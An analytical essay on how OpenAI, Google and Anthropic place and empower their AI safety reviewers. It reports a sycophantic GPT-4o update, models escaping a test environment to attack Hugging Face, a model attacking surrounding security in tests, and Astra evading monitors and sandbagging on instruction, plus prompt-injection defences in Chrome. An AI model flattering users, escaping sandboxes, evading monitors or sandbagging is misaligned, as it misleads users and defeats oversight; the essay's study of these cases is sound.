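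The board of directors has a Safety and Security Committee above all this. In an update for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". The framework of two months later is vaguer, letting the committee review decisions and demand information but giving the power to reverse a decision to the board as a whole. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it assured the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release. OpenAI has also shared a review board with Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models to its own customers.

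OpenAI's committee can stop a launch, but the launch goes ahead unless it does. Its members are directors who meet occasionally, and they would have to notice a problem in someone else's summary and act on it before the launch date. In the Navy, by contrast, any of three offices can hold a submarine in port while its builders produce the missing evidence.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, ten days after publishing the framework, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. The framework's rules were not designed to catch such problems. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained what had gone wrong in a post on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

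The update combined several changes that had each looked useful when tested separately. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs up. People often like to hear that they are right, so this reward favoured agreeable answers. OpenAI initially concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally gave good results, and the small number of users who then tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, although its staff had discussed the danger for some time and its researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. None of that research was yet part of the release process.

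OpenAI also asks expert staff to talk with each new model before launch. Some of these testers said this one "felt" slightly off. They did not name flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in its tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against the favourable figures and launched the update because users in the trial had liked it. It later admitted this was the wrong decision.

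A larger A/B test would not have helped, because the test measured whether users liked the answers, and the fault was that the answers pleased users too much. More users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. Bell's inspectors were similarly limited in catching faults in a telephone's design.

The expert testers had noticed something they could not yet put into words, as often happens with tacit knowledge. They would have needed a measurement to stop the update, and nobody had built a test that could produce one. Thiokol's engineers had the same difficulty with cold O-rings the night before Challenger flew. The stakes at OpenAI were far lower, though some users were relying on ChatGPT for mental health advice. OpenAI could also undo its mistake. Complaints spread within two days, and restoring the old version took about a day.

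The Safety Advisory Group probably had no reason to examine this update. The framework covers an update to an existing model only if it could plausibly reach a new danger threshold, and flattery would not reach one because it does not threaten thousands of lives at once. In the April revision, OpenAI had also removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks and left it to its general rules for model behavior.

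The case supports both sides of the argument about where to put reviewers. OpenAI's researchers knew about the problem, but no one had built a launch test for it, and putting safety staff closer to research and product might have fixed that. But testers did take part before the launch, and OpenAI overruled them, a decision that moving them closer would not have changed. OpenAI promised afterwards to treat personality, deception and similar problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trials looked good.

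### One executive for research and safety

In July 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Wired first reported the memo. Heidecke, head of safety systems for two years, was leaving after five years at OpenAI, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. According to The Next Web, the reorganization was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader, so it was partly a return to an older arrangement.

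Chen said he wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in the company's important choices about its models, products and launches. OpenAI's fast pace of releases strengthens this argument. The company had already explained in the 2025 framework that it could build and release better models more often than before, because its newer methods did not always need as much training. Reviewers who join during training can raise problems well before the launch date, and the studies of drug approvals suggest that people review worst when a deadline is close.

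Critics replied that a team reporting to research has less power to delay or block a product. Formally, the move took no such power away. The advisory group still makes recommendations, the chief executive still decides and the board can still reverse him. But the advisory group judges a model largely from the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report, and the people who supply the evidence for those reports now report to an executive who is also responsible for building better models. OpenAI has therefore moved further towards embedded review in how it produces evidence, and the advisory group has no veto to offset this.

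### What happened to Preparedness

The reorganization also affected the Preparedness team, which measured catastrophic risks. In mid-July, Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that OpenAI still had a head of Preparedness. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the newspaper's account and added that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

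OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain, now described as head of safety. Constantin added the denial to her article and acknowledged that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

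The two accounts match on most practical details. In both, senior specialists are responsible for separate areas of risk, and the Financial Times also reported that they work within existing teams. The accounts differ on whether these specialists still form a Preparedness team. The difference may be mostly in the name, but it matters if the old team had people whose job was to compare all the risks of one model and the new arrangement has none.

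Constantin's original article argued that no single team could now see the whole picture. Jain, who manages all the specialists, might see it, and the advisory group should too. But some of the most serious hazards do involve more than one specialty. OpenAI's own framework warns that a model that can carry out long cyberattacks by itself might get past the company's monitoring, and so damage its ability to track every other risk. A biologist who relies on that monitoring to catch people asking for help with a virus needs to hear about this from the cybersecurity specialists. Because each risk has a separate owner, OpenAI has to manage the connections between them, much like those between the car parts that Gokpinar and colleagues studied.

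### Robinson's objection

On 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). So he had seen what the company knew about each of those products at launch and what it was willing to publish.

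Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and improves its protections in response. He accepted that OpenAI had thrived this way, but argued that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wrote that these failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He considered his former colleagues clever and well-meaning, but thought the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care.

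The safety staffer who quit OpenAI wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, where several layers of backup and slow, careful planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He also held up aviation as a model, Japan Today reports in *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. He wrote, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

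Trial and error is a good way to find faults that show up only when many people use a product, as the FDA learned with drugs. GPT-4o is a fairly good example of the method working, since users noticed the fault at once and OpenAI reversed it. The method fails when harm is slow to appear, as with Vioxx, or when nobody can undo it. OpenAI partly accepts this in its framework. It tracks a risk only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and it acknowledges that experience from past launches may not be enough to guard against harms that have never happened. So Robinson and OpenAI, in its written policy, agree that trial and error can't be the main protection against a catastrophe, but they disagree about whether the company acts accordingly.

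His comparison with other industries is less straightforward. Nuclear engineers run similar plants for decades, while OpenAI changes its product every few weeks. Aviation's layers of protection failed to keep the flawed 737 MAX out of service because Boeing's own employees staffed several of them. Having as many layers at OpenAI would achieve little if they all relied on the same test results.

Robinson blamed the company's pace and culture, so his objection would also apply to an independent safety office, which would have to work at the same pace. Chen's plan to have reviewers join projects early also depends on time. If the company trains and ships models faster than reviewers can study them, the reviewers will only learn sooner about problems that nobody has time to fix.

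### GPT-6 Astra

The new structure faced its first serious test within weeks. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI was still dealing with that incident on 7 August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Astra had not been involved in the attack.

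OpenAI stopped the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. After the Hugging Face incident, it had already paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held its largest planned training run for longer. It restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level, and judged the safeguards sufficient. It released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

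Part of this response supports Chen's case for integration. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors what models do during training and uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

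This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that Challenger was not ready to launch. It also needs reviewers who know the training run well enough to judge an alarm in half an hour, and a distant compliance office would struggle to provide them. OpenAI now also requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation, a check that it behaves as intended, before staff can use it.

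The way OpenAI applied its rule for Critical models is less reassuring. The 2025 framework did not define what safeguards such a model would need in cybersecurity, and it required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified them. In August OpenAI instead let some Astra training and testing continue under its new controls while it strengthened them. It could answer that the rule did not apply until it formally rated the model Critical on 1 September. But in May it had told regulators that, as a precaution, it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. OpenAI also developed the protections and judged them sufficient itself, all in less than four weeks.

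Astra did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's published results. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests that testers had disguised to get past its training, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave models a very hard task and the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. Without the protections OpenAI uses in its products, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of one set of these tests, and Astra never did.

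With a refusal rate of 91.5%, OpenAI could not rely on the model's refusals alone. If someone made ten such attempts and each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would get through about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also scans requests with separate software, restricts advanced hacking features to approved users and investigates suspicious accounts, so this estimate does not mean the release was unsafe.

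The release documents also included bad news. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, the text that models produce while working through a problem and that the monitors read. When testers told Astra to do badly on an evaluation on purpose, it could avoid detection. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage that testers had asked for. OpenAI stressed that it had told the model to hide in most of these cases. Even so, several of the protections OpenAI was relying on depend on monitors being able to read what a model is doing.

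Publishing such a result counts in favour of the new structure, since a research executive worried only about the launch would have preferred to leave it out. But OpenAI did not report what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended in either September post, so outsiders can't tell whether the group was satisfied or the chief executive accepted a risk against its advice. By contrast, NASA's record of the decision to fly Discovery in 2006 showed who had objected and who had overruled them.

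The delay may also have had more to do with the Hugging Face incident than with the reorganization. In the study by Haunschild and colleagues, drug companies became more careful for a while after a serious error, and OpenAI had just had an error of that kind. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it would probably have been cautious whoever the safety teams reported to.

Constantin reported that OpenAI shelved the launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, at the start of October after it failed the company's own safety tests. OpenAI had been preparing to launch it about four weeks after the last version, which fits Robinson's description of a sprint, but the company did stop. However, a failed test is the easiest reason to give for stopping. GPT-4o had passed its tests, and the people who warned about it could say only that something felt wrong.

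## Google: a responsibility team moved into the research lab and out again

Google has put the people who review its AI in a compliance office, a general research division, a trust and safety department and DeepMind, the lab that builds its Gemini models. It gave a reasonable explanation each time. In August 2026, a month after OpenAI brought its safety teams under a research executive, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was about to move roughly 90 responsibility staff out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying. An earlier review team worked in that division from 2022 until early 2024, when Google split the team up.

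### Reviewing from the compliance office

In 2018 Google published its AI Principles, which listed aims such as avoiding unfair bias and ruled out certain uses, including weapons. A team called Responsible Innovation applied them to projects across the company. In 2022 Google enlarged this team and moved it into the Office of Compliance and Integrity, part of global affairs. Google wanted "more centralized governance across all Google product areas", according to its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022).

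Google illustrated its review process with Parti and Imagen, two programs that make pictures from written descriptions. Reviewers saw that people could use the programs to fake photographs or make violent and pornographic images, so Google stopped them from drawing people, even in internal tests. Employees were disappointed, partly because rival programs had no such limit. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and showed that existing software could pick out the photorealistic ones. With that evidence, Google allowed pictures of people as long as no face looked like a photograph. It still did not release Imagen to the public, partly because the program tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match jobs to gender stereotypes.

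The researchers had to produce evidence before Google relaxed the limit, so the burden of proof fell on the people who wanted more freedom, as it does in the Navy's submarine program. But Google chose this example itself, and it comes from a time when the company was under little pressure to release products. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within four months Google had released a rival chatbot, Bard.

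A central team also has to find out what is happening in hundreds of projects it does not work on. Google partly addressed this with a network of volunteers, who could spend up to a fifth of their working hours advising on the principles and testing products for harm. By Google's count, the network grew from 75 people at the end of 2021 to 423 in 98 offices a year later. The volunteers knew their own products better than the compliance office could. But they needed their managers' approval to take part, so a manager facing a deadline could keep them on other work.

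Wired reported in January 2024 that Google was splitting up Responsible Innovation after its leader, Jen Gennai, left, and moving staff to Trust and Safety, which deals with abuse of Google's products. In April, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that the company had recently moved some responsibility teams to Trust and Safety, without naming them, and was investing more in that department's testing of AI. Responsible Innovation had been in a central office, outside any research or product group, for about two years, but that position did not protect it from reorganization.

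### Into the lab

Other responsibility researchers worked in Google Research, a division whose work ranged from quantum computing to health. In April 2023 Google took the Brain team out of that division and merged it with DeepMind. Google said the combined lab would help it build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". But according to Fortune (2023), the work on responsible AI stayed in Google Research, under James Manyika. The model builders from Brain and DeepMind were now together, in a different division from many of the people studying how to use models responsibly.

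In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini app from generating pictures of people, after users who asked for German soldiers of the 1940s got racially diverse groups. Google explained that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where that made no sense. The company had known about the opposite fault, too little diversity, since its work on Imagen, and its correction for that fault caused the new one. The app team belonged to the division that ran search and advertising, while the image model came from elsewhere in the company. This kind of mistake is hard to find by testing the model alone, though nobody has shown that the separation caused it. Pichai told staff the results were unacceptable and promised structural changes and a better launch process.

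Two months later he moved the responsible AI teams in Google Research to DeepMind, writing in *Building for our AI future* that they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". He said this move and the transfers to Trust and Safety would make it clearer who was accountable at each stage and improve the flow of information between models, products and users. Von Hippel's work on sticky information supports moving the teams closer to the models. But the plan also created a new division between reviewers who would know the models and reviewers who would know the products and how people abused them.

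In October 2024 Google moved the Gemini app team into DeepMind too. In *The AI opportunity*, Pichai (2024) expected the move to bring better feedback, more efficient post-training and "fast deployment of our new models in the Gemini app". The teams behind AI Studio and the Gemini API, which outside programmers use to build on Google's models, also joined the lab, according to Digital Watch's *AI teams merged into Google's DeepMind for faster progress*.

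DeepMind now contained both a research team and a product team, so work passed from one to the other inside a single organization. This was useful for studying how chatbots affect their users. A chatbot's effect on a lonely user depends partly on what the model learned in training and partly on what the app adds, such as memory or a voice. The responsibility researchers were in the same lab as the people who worked on the model and the app.

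### Two reviews for one product

Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) describes the company's release process. DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the release of each model. Applications go through separate reviews, which combine a company-wide launch system, central risk experts and several forums for particular kinds of application. A product that puts Gemini inside a web browser therefore needs two sets of approvals, one for the model and another for what the browser lets it do.

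DeepMind also has a Responsibility and Safety Council that evaluates its research, projects and collaborations. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* lists the council's co-chairs as Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice-president for responsibility. An AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, considers longer-term risks, but it only makes recommendations.

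Google tests whether the model has reached any of the company's "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm if nobody added protections, for example by helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Google has added a level for harmful manipulation, which is a model's ability to systematically change people's beliefs or behaviour in ways that could do severe harm. When Google launched Gemini 3, it published a report on how it had tested the model against these levels. It also gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to the model and used outside testers, including Apollo Research.

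The application reviews deal with dangers that depend on the product. For example, when Google let Gemini carry out tasks in its Chrome browser, it had to guard against instructions hidden in web pages. Google added a second AI model that can veto actions that don't match the user's request. It also limited which sites' data the first model can access and added software that scans pages for hidden instructions. The browser asks the user to confirm sensitive actions, such as payments.

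Having two reviews makes sense, because DeepMind can't foresee every use of a model and a browser team can't rerun all the tests for biological weapons. But each side may count on the other. Google also trained Gemini 3 to resist hidden instructions, so it has defences against the same attack in both the model and the browser. If, to use invented figures, the model follows 2% of these instructions and the browser's defences miss 10% of them, an attack gets past both 0.2% of the time when the two kinds of failure are unrelated. But if the browser's defences miss all the attacks that succeed against the model, the figure is 2%. No test of the model or the browser alone would show which case applies.

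Google attacks the complete Chrome system with automated tests, which should reveal some of these overlaps. It reports that a team of human testers ran more than 350 exercises on its products in 2025, and it has created another team to evaluate new kinds of system, such as agents and assistants that draw on a user's personal data. If the browser team finds that a fault comes from the model, it can hold back its own feature, but other Google products may already be running the same model. Google's description of the two reviews does not explain who would then decide whether to withdraw the model.

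### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model, its limits and its safety tests. Google called the release experimental. At first only developers and paying users of the Gemini app could use the model, but within a week Google had opened it to free users of the app. In early April it began charging developers for a preview version. Google published the model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. The card was six pages long and included little about tests for dangerous capabilities. Google published a fuller version near the end of the month.

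Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on the Gemini models, said Google had already tested the model for safety and attacked it to look for weaknesses. She said the company used experimental releases to collect feedback and would publish the card when the model became generally available. If so, Google tested the model on time and was late only in publishing the card, a much smaller failing than releasing an untested model.

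In 2023, Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on its significant new models, including their safety evaluations, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024 it made further promises about openness. In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them.

The argument was about what counted as a release. Google labeled the model experimental, so the paperwork wasn't due, but to users it was a product in an app that millions of people could open. An application review can approve putting an experimental model into an app while the people responsible for the model's documents wait for a later milestone, and both can be following their own rules. NASA made a similar mistake in the other direction when it declared the space shuttle operational. In both cases, the safety requirements depended on a label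 that the organization could choose.

Google later disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. The model had not reached the critical capability level itself, but Google thought a revised version might within months and had sped up its work on protections. Outsiders using the model in its first weeks had no Google documents from which to learn this.

The episode counts against the idea that putting everyone in one lab prevents such gaps. By March 2025 the model builders, the app team and the responsibility researchers had all been in DeepMind for at least five months. Google moved the app team there to speed up deployment, and this may have worked well enough that the product came out before the documents. But Google fixed the problem, at least for the Gemini 3 launch later that year, by publishing a safety report with the model while the responsibility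 team was still in the lab.

### Out of the lab

On 5 August 2026 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, stopped running the lab and became its chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, took over and now reports to Pichai. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, by Pichai and Hassabis, lists Kavukcuoglu's responsibilities as Gemini's development, research on the most advanced AI, the Gemini app and the teams serving developers. The app had more than 950 million monthly users.

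Pichai told the lab to "continue to move fast". Google was struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). It was also concentrating its AI leadership at its headquarters in Mountain View, California, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026).

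The Wall Street Journal's report about the responsibility team appeared about three weeks later. Its reporter was Erin Woo, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), and the newspaper had seen an internal email and staff discussions on a message board. Other outlets mostly summarized the Journal's story, so their agreement adds little evidence. Google defended the move in its reply to the newspaper and did not deny it. The report came before the transfer, which was due in early September, so it covers what Google planned and what staff feared, but not whether all 90 people moved on schedule or how their work has gone since.

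The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically. Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an unsigned summary that is weaker evidence than the newspaper's own account, adds that other safety teams, covering model behaviour, privacy and security, would stay in the lab. According to the same summary, the team being moved would keep its access to DeepMind's computers, so its 90 people could still run large tests.

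Their main fear was that they would no longer know what to test. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, they expected to see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, which would make it harder to ask the right research questions. The designers in von Hippel and Tyre's study of factory machines had the same problem. Access to computers doesn't solve it, because a tester with plenty of computing power can still spend a month on an old risk if nobody tells them that the newest model has started behaving oddly.

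Google replied that many of its teams work on safety and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". That may be right, because specialists spread over several divisions may repeat one another's tests or each assume that another team is handling a danger. But the division between those who know the models and those who know the products dates from Google's changes in 2024. The head of Trust and Safety and the head of responsibility at DeepMind had already presented Google's work together in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026), so the two groups had some contact before the move. Google had justified the 2024 change by saying the researchers needed to be close to the models, and it did not explain in its published reply why that had become less important.

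### Independent of whom?

Leaving DeepMind does give the team one kind of independence. If it had stayed, it would have reported up through Kavukcuoglu, who has to catch up with two competitors and is also responsible for an app with nearly a billion users. In global affairs, someone else decides the team's budget and promotions, so a reviewer who thinks a launch should wait no longer needs the person responsible for that launch to approve her raise.

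Her new managers in global affairs also have interests of their own, because they argue Google's case to governments. That can include arguing that a proposed rule is unnecessary or that the company already handles a risk well. A result showing that Gemini gives useful help with a biological weapon would be awkward for them. They would have reasons to delay publication, soften the wording or steer the next study toward a safer subject, even if they didn't try to suppress the result. Research on psychological harm could be especially exposed, because regulators and people suing the company might use it. The reports don't show that Google's managers have done any of this.

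The same interests could sometimes help. Global affairs deals with angry legislators when a safety report is late, so it has a stronger reason than a product manager to insist that the report is ready on launch day. It also includes the compliance office. A responsibility team there might be good at preventing another dispute like the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro. It would probably be worse at handling a strange result that no regulator has asked about, because contact with the people training the models matters most in those cases.

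A bigger difficulty is that the responsibility team may not be able to block a model. Google says the Launch Review forum in DeepMind approves models, and it has not announced any change to this. If the forum keeps that power, the team would resemble the FDA's drug safety office before 2007, which could only advise the office that had approved the drugs. NASA's technical authorities also sit outside the projects they check, but they can refuse a project's request for an exception. Google would benefit more from keeping its team separate if the forum needed the team's signature to approve a model. Google's public description of the forum does not name the members or explain what happens when a reviewer objects.

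Both reporting lines lead to Pichai. He can settle disputes between DeepMind and global affairs, but he is also the person pressing the lab to go faster. Reviewers would be independent of that pressure only if they could take their concerns to the board or to someone outside Google.

Some of the staff were worried enough to ask for transfers to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. The refusal kept the group together, which has some value if its members rely on one another's knowledge of the tests, but it risked losing people to other companies when AI researchers could easily find work. Google might have done better to leave a few of them in the lab, in regular contact with their former colleagues. Following Jack Morton's rule at Bell Laboratories, it could also have gotten the same benefit by moving the whole team to the new division but keeping its desks beside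 the people who train Gemini.

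## Anthropic: a named officer, and the laws on assigning responsibility

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer both approve the company's assessments of catastrophic risk. The officer seems to have more formal power than reviewers at OpenAI, whose safety group can only make recommendations, or at Google, which has not explained what happens when a reviewer objects to a Gemini model. But in 2024 Anthropic gave the job to its chief science officer, who also has a large part in building the Claude models.

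### What the officer does

The officer's post comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary set of rules whose current version took effect on 8 July. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models on the basis of the company's risk assessments, checks major contracts against the policy and monitors whether safety work gets enough resources. The officer also receives reports of breaches, proposes changes to the policy and decides what unclear wording in it means.

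The officer has a lot of power over rules that they also have to follow. Lawrence Mulloy could waive his own launch constraint on the space shuttle's boosters, and an officer who interprets a rule can sometimes get the same result by reading it narrowly. Changing the text is harder, because the board must approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to choose some of its directors and whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

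Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the models it has released and on some that only its staff use. The company's specialists write a draft, and colleagues check it for weaknesses. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans. Because the policy gives this decision to both of them, the officer can apparently block an assessment by refusing to approve it. The policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree.

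The board and the Trust usually receive the report after that decision. They have to approve it only if Anthropic is relying heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. Requiring a second approval in that case is sensible, because a company in a race could use the argument to justify almost anything.

The Trust can also demand an outside review and approves the reviewers, powers Anthropic added in April 2026. Otherwise, an outside review is required only if the report covers a model that can dramatically speed up AI research and the public version omits too much for an outsider to judge the risk. At least 200 employees must see the full report. Until July, the policy promised it to all staff with regular clearance, but Anthropic decided that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

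Employees can report a suspected breach anonymously or under their own names, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. They can go to the officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, one of the recipients must be a director. The board gets a summary of the reports every quarter. About once a year, Anthropic pays an outsider to check whether it followed the policy's procedures. The outsider could confirm that the officer approved a report, but does not assess whether approving it was wise.

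### The officer's other job and the safety teams

The policy does not name the officer. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, took the role in 2024, according to AI Productivity. He succeeded another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, who was then chief technology officer. If Kaplan still holds the post, Anthropic's most powerful safety reviewer is also one of its most senior researchers.

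Kaplan can understand a strange test result without waiting for a summary, and a co-founder is harder to intimidate than most compliance officers. But his reputation depends on the models, and as a founder he presumably owns a lot of Anthropic's shares, which began trading in November 2026. The policy bars outside reviewers from having any financial interest in the company, a standard that a founder with shares would not meet.

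Anthropic has told the public less about where its safety teams report. According to news coverage, Jan Leike reported to Kaplan when he left OpenAI in 2024 to work on alignment at Anthropic. That may have changed since, and the policy gives no reporting line for the alignment team or for the safeguards team, which builds protections against misuse.

Anthropic did move one team, the Frontier Red Team, which tests how dangerous the models' abilities could become. In March 2026 it was put into a new Anthropic Institute under the co-founder Jack Clark, together with Anthropic's economists and its researchers on social effects. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* web page still listed the team under research in November and described part of its work as giving evidence to policymakers. The move resembles Google's plan for its responsibility team because in both cases the team joins colleagues who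 deal with the outside world, but Anthropic's institute is a research body and Google's global affairs group is not.

Anthropic has also moved staff from capability work to safety, the reverse of the usual complaint. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company transferred dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others in late November. They included several of its most senior capability leads. They have recent tacit knowledge of how Anthropic trains its models, which reviewers in a separate office tend to lack, but they will also be reviewing methods they helped to invent.

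### One model, released in two forms

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model as two products. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners, starting with organizations that defend critical software. The public got Claude Fable 5, the same model with extra filters. If a filter detects a request about hacking, for example, an older, weaker model answers instead.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the tests that led to this. Anthropic's staff tried the model in their own work, and outside groups tested it, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic concluded that the model could help people make known chemical or biological weapons but had not crossed its threshold for new ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without filters, the model could significantly help a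 well-funded group.

Fable 5's safety depended on filters added to the model later, so testing the model alone could not have settled whether it was safe to release. Anthropic therefore tested the model with and without the filters, and attacked the filters themselves. It has since built an automated system for such attacks. The company reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met its goal of finding ways past its biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bounty programme combined.

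Anthropic fixed some faults in the product instead of the model. The new model did worse than earlier ones in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic largely corrected this by changing the standing instructions in its own chatbot. Other companies that build products on the model don't automatically get those instructions. Anthropic said it was working on the problem in the training of future models, so in this case what the reviewers learned at release did reach the trainers.

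Two days after the launch, Anthropic also changed how Fable 5 responds to people who want help building rival AI models. The system card's list of corrections includes this change but not who approved it.

The policy's four danger thresholds do not include cyberattacks, which were a main reason for releasing the model in two forms. Anthropic had already kept an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of its hacking ability. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an online summary, describes that decision as a separate judgment that the policy did not require. So Anthropic made one of its most cautious decisions of the year outside the process that the officer administers. This is to the company's credit, but people outside it can't rely on it to make similar decisions when no rule requires them.

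The next Risk Report, in August, was less reassuring about models that the public could not use. One of its disclosures became a headline in The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, although it thought its arguments probably still supported the old rating of "very low". Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to expect little from these reports, because Anthropic was revealing alarming things it could have kept to itself, though he was assuming that it had not left out the worst.

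Anthropic had two unusual reviewers for this report, METR and Claude itself, which got access to internal messages, documents and code. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's terms. METR's staff worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or cut any passage. Anthropic cut nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. But readers can know this only because METR disclosed the terms, and if Anthropic had used its veto, the review might not have been published.

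### The promise to pause

In the first version of the policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, describes how the company replaced this approach on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now lists the measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do, and separately those it thinks the whole industry should take. It no longer commits to taking the industry-wide measures on its own.

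Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Withdrawing a promise openly before a crisis also has some merit if the company no longer expects to keep it.

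Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk of catastrophe is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched their protections.

Both conditions depend on what rivals are doing in secret, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often not know enough to tell whether they apply. The first would seldom apply anyway, because the leading American companies are, by Amodei's account, rarely more than a few months apart. The old rule required a pause whenever protections were missing. Anyone invoking the new one must also prove something about other companies, which is even harder than what Thiokol's engineers had to prove about their own booster.

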